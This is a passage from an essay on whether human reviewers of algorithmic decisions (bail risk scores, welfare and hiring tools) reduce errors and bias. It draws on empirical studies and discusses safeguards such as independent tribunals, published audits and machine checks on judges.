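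Race also affects when judges depart from a score. Virginia gave judges a score as advice on which offenders were low-risk enough to avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges tended to depart from this advice in favour of defendants with traits such as having a job. Departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think prejudice may be the reason, but the judges could also have been reacting to facts missing from the researchers' data.

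A reviewer can reduce errors in every group and still make a system less equal. Suppose a score wrongly recommends prison for 20 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 white defendants. If a judge spares 5 of those 20 Black defendants and 10 of those 20 white defendants, 15 Black defendants and 10 white defendants are still wrongly imprisoned. Both groups are better off than under the score alone, but the judge has introduced a gap between them.

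Legal scholars often worry that officials will defer to machines without thinking, which psychologists call automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of this among judges. In Virginia, the score's influence on sentences fell over time. But the evidence comes from a few tools in American courts, and officials with heavy caseloads and tight deadlines may behave differently.

### Officials and employers as reviewers

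Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested automation bias and what they call selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Their Dutch participants decided which of several teachers should lose their job, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert.

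The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied whether the teacher with the worst prediction seemed to belong to an ethnic minority. Participants followed negative advice more often when it matched the stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The machine therefore did not create the bias, but a reviewer who behaves this way corrects a machine's mistakes less often for people whom stereotypes already harm.

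The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal at the Dutch tax authority. Relying partly on an algorithm, the authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have guessed what the experiment was about, or may never have shared the bias.

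The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with the kind of people who would review decisions at work (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some got a generic AI that discriminated by sex, and others got one programmed to be fair.

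The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still affected them. Making the AI fair therefore reduced discrimination more than human oversight did. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. A job applicant who distrusts employers would have little reason to be reassured by such reviewers.

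### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Some simple algebra shows why review can fail even when reviewers catch many mistakes. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *r* the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and *s* the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Then:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Human review reduces errors only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. If a machine gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who reverses half of those mistakes but also overturns 6% of the 900 correct decisions removes 50 errors and adds 54.

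| Machine's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong decision than a right one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |

The more accurate the machine, the more selective its reviewers have to be. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a country may reasonably prefer paying ten undeserved benefits to refusing one that is deserved. Colorado's approach suits that preference because people can request review only after an adverse decision. It also suits claimants who distrust officials and so fear routine review more than an appeal.

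### Does a weak check make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. Green examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms well, which the evidence contradicts. A government can still point to the reviewer when critics object to a flawed algorithm, so the rule helps it adopt a system it should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the reviewer. The public might accept this, since respondents in Ozer and colleagues' study blamed a judge no less when they also blamed the algorithm.

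Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to show evidence that any human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

Bad human review is arguably a reason to improve it. Most of the reviewers in these studies had little training in when to overrule the machine, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for such training. The differences between bail judges suggest that some are good at knowing when to overrule it, so courts could learn from them. In the randomised trial, removing the judges would have led to more mistakes.

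The reply gives a good reason to keep human review, but it doesn't provide the evidence Green demands. Colorado's definition of meaningful review rules out several obvious faults, such as reviewers who lack authority or never see the original evidence, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers who meet it catch more errors. Green's objection still holds if an agency is allowed to launch a doubtful system now because it promises good reviewers later.

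### Reasons for review that don't depend on public opinion

Some reasons for human review would hold even if nobody found it reassuring. A court can make an official explain a decision under oath and hold that official responsible for it, but it can't do either with a program. This is a reason to make a named person answerable for each decision, though that person needn't have checked it beforehand.

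Correcting errors is a separate reason for human review, and its strength depends on the particular machine and its reviewers. A judge can consider that a defendant missed a hearing because they were in hospital, which a risk score built from criminal records can't take into account. An experiment can measure whether judges use such information well enough to outweigh the errors they add.

People also need to be able to stop a whole system. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, so a student who worked only in the summer could appear to have worked while claiming benefits. An official checking files one at a time could have cancelled that student's debt, but only someone with power over the whole scheme could have ended the scheme. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to halt a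 system, but someone also has to notice a pattern across thousands of cases.

None of these reasons establishes that review makes people accept decisions. People's confidence in review may not match how well it works. A claimant may be unmoved by a reviewer who halves the number of errors, or reassured by one who approves every decision. Laux and colleagues argue that trust is justified only when it matches how trustworthy something is. On that view, a government that wants to be trusted should first find out whether its reviewers are trustworthy.

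### Safeguards that don't assume trust in the reviewer

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, suggests treating reviewers as democracies treat politicians, by assuming they are fallible and designing the rules accordingly. Several safeguards follow this approach, but most have had little testing with automated decisions, so some of the best evidence comes from other settings.

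#### A choice between human and machine

Letting people choose between a machine and an official would serve both those who fear a prejudiced official and those who want a hearing. California comes closest to offering this choice. Businesses there must either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a human who can overturn it. Exceptions include some tools that only assess applicants' ability and don't unlawfully discriminate.

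But none of these laws lets someone who distrusts the human decision maker insist on a machine, which is what a driver who fears the police would want.

Giving people a real choice between a human and a machine would be expensive, because an institution would have to maintain two usable systems. People would also pick whichever seemed more lenient. A defendant with a clean record would choose the score and one with a sympathetic story would choose the judge, so two people with the same record could get different results. The default would also matter, since Bambauer and Risch's respondents tended to stay with whichever they had been assigned.

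Letting people choose between a human and a machine may not make decisions more acceptable to them. Chugunova and Luhan's participants rated decisions from the type of decision maker they had chosen no more highly than others. But those participants were dividing small sums with a stranger. Choice might matter more to someone who wants to avoid an encounter with a police officer, because avoiding it benefits them whatever the decision.

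#### Reviewers from outside the institution

An outside reviewer has no colleagues to protect and no earlier decision to defend. But outside review takes longer, requires paying the staff of a second body, and loses some expertise, since outsiders may not know how the office works. Outside reviewers also need access to the machine's inputs and the original file, or they can review only what the institution chooses to show them.

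British disability benefits offer some evidence. A claimant who is refused must normally ask the government department to reconsider before appealing to an independent tribunal. For years, official statistics have shown that the tribunal sides with claimants in well over half of the cases it hears, a far higher share than the department changes when it reconsiders.

The tribunal's independence is only part of the explanation. Claimants with weak cases may give up before reaching it, and those who continue can bring new evidence and speak in person. Still, many people whom the department's own reviewers turned down got their money because the tribunal looked at their cases again. The department's reviewers were checking human decisions, but an official who defends a colleague's refusal could just as easily defend one made by the department's software.

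#### Reviewers who represent those affected

A reviewer from the claimant's own community may understand circumstances that others miss, and the claimant may expect less contempt from them. Earlier evidence suggests that officials who share people's background can change how those people see an institution, even when it performs worse. Such a reviewer could therefore make a bad system look better without improving it.

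There is evidence that the racial makeup of jury pools affects verdicts. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, studied felony trials in Florida, where chance determined who was in the jury pool on a given day. When the pool was all white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person.

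This favours mixed panels over matching each claimant with one similar reviewer. Matching would also force institutions to classify people by race and would overload staff from small minorities. But three reviewers who each spend 20 minutes on a file use an hour of staff time, which an office might be able to spare for prison sentences but not for every parking fine.

#### Recorded reasons for overrides

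Reviewers who must write down why they overruled a machine have to find a reason they are willing to defend, and others can later look for patterns in those reasons. Colorado's law requires organisations to keep records for at least three years after a decision, so investigators could search them.

Reviewers who must explain only their overrides have an incentive to agree with the machine. An institution could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed. That would add to the workload, but it would show whether the reviewer had read the file.

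Some evidence supports holding reviewers accountable. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Requiring a brief written reason may not be enough, though. In Kentucky, a 2011 law set a default bail decision based on a risk score and made judges give a reason for departing from it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges still overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. A judge can write "flight risk" in either case, so the disparity became visible only when thousands of decisions were compared.

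#### Published audits of humans and machines

To make that comparison, an audit should cover the machine's recommendations, the reviewers' changes and the final decisions, so that people can see whether review helps and whom it helps. An audit of the machine alone could miss a pattern like Virginia's, in which the reviewers add the inequality.

Publishing evidence of bias seems to change the behaviour of both companies and individuals. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, followed three companies after an audit showed that their face-analysis programs did badly on darker-skinned women. All three released new versions, and error rates for these women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, found that racial bias in American basketball referees' decisions disappeared after the press reported a study of it. Referees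 work in public and on camera, so officials in a closed office may feel less pressure.

Auditing courts is harder, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Researchers get around this by comparing lenient and strict judges who are randomly assigned similar cases. Auditors also have to choose a measure of fairness. If reoffending rates differ between groups, a risk score generally can't be equally reliable for each group and also have equal false alarm rates. An institution that chooses its own measure could pick the one that makes its decisions look fairest.

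Auditors also need data on traits such as ethnicity, which people who distrust an institution may not want to share. The amended AI Act lets organisations that use high-risk systems process such data to detect bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. Laux and colleagues criticised the original proposal for letting developers judge most risks themselves before selling a system. They argue that trustworthiness requires repeated checks on both the institution and the machine.

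#### Machine checks on human decisions

A machine can also review a human's decisions. The official decides first, and a program then flags decisions that look out of line, for example because the official usually treats similar cases more leniently. This keeps a person responsible and offers some protection from that person's prejudices. Some of Parker and colleagues' participants hoped for something similar, with AI checking their doctors.

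Research on bail suggests that judges make mistakes such a program could find. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct, mainly failing to appear in court, almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it left out inconsistencies caused by things like a judge's bad day or a defendant's manner.

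Using the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. In simulations, letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes improved results, but replacing judges altogether had less clear benefits. This favours a targeted check over full automation, but in practice a judge who receives a warning can ignore it, as judges often ignore risk scores.

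The check could also mislead. If police arrest Black residents more often for the same behaviour, a model trained on arrests will overstate their risk, and it may flag a fair release as a mistake. Judges may object that such warnings threaten their independence, particularly if a government ministry controls the program. A defendant who distrusts the court also has little reason to trust a check that the court runs on itself. An outside inspector with the power to reopen cases could run it instead, but would need the court's files and a budget that the court doesn't control.
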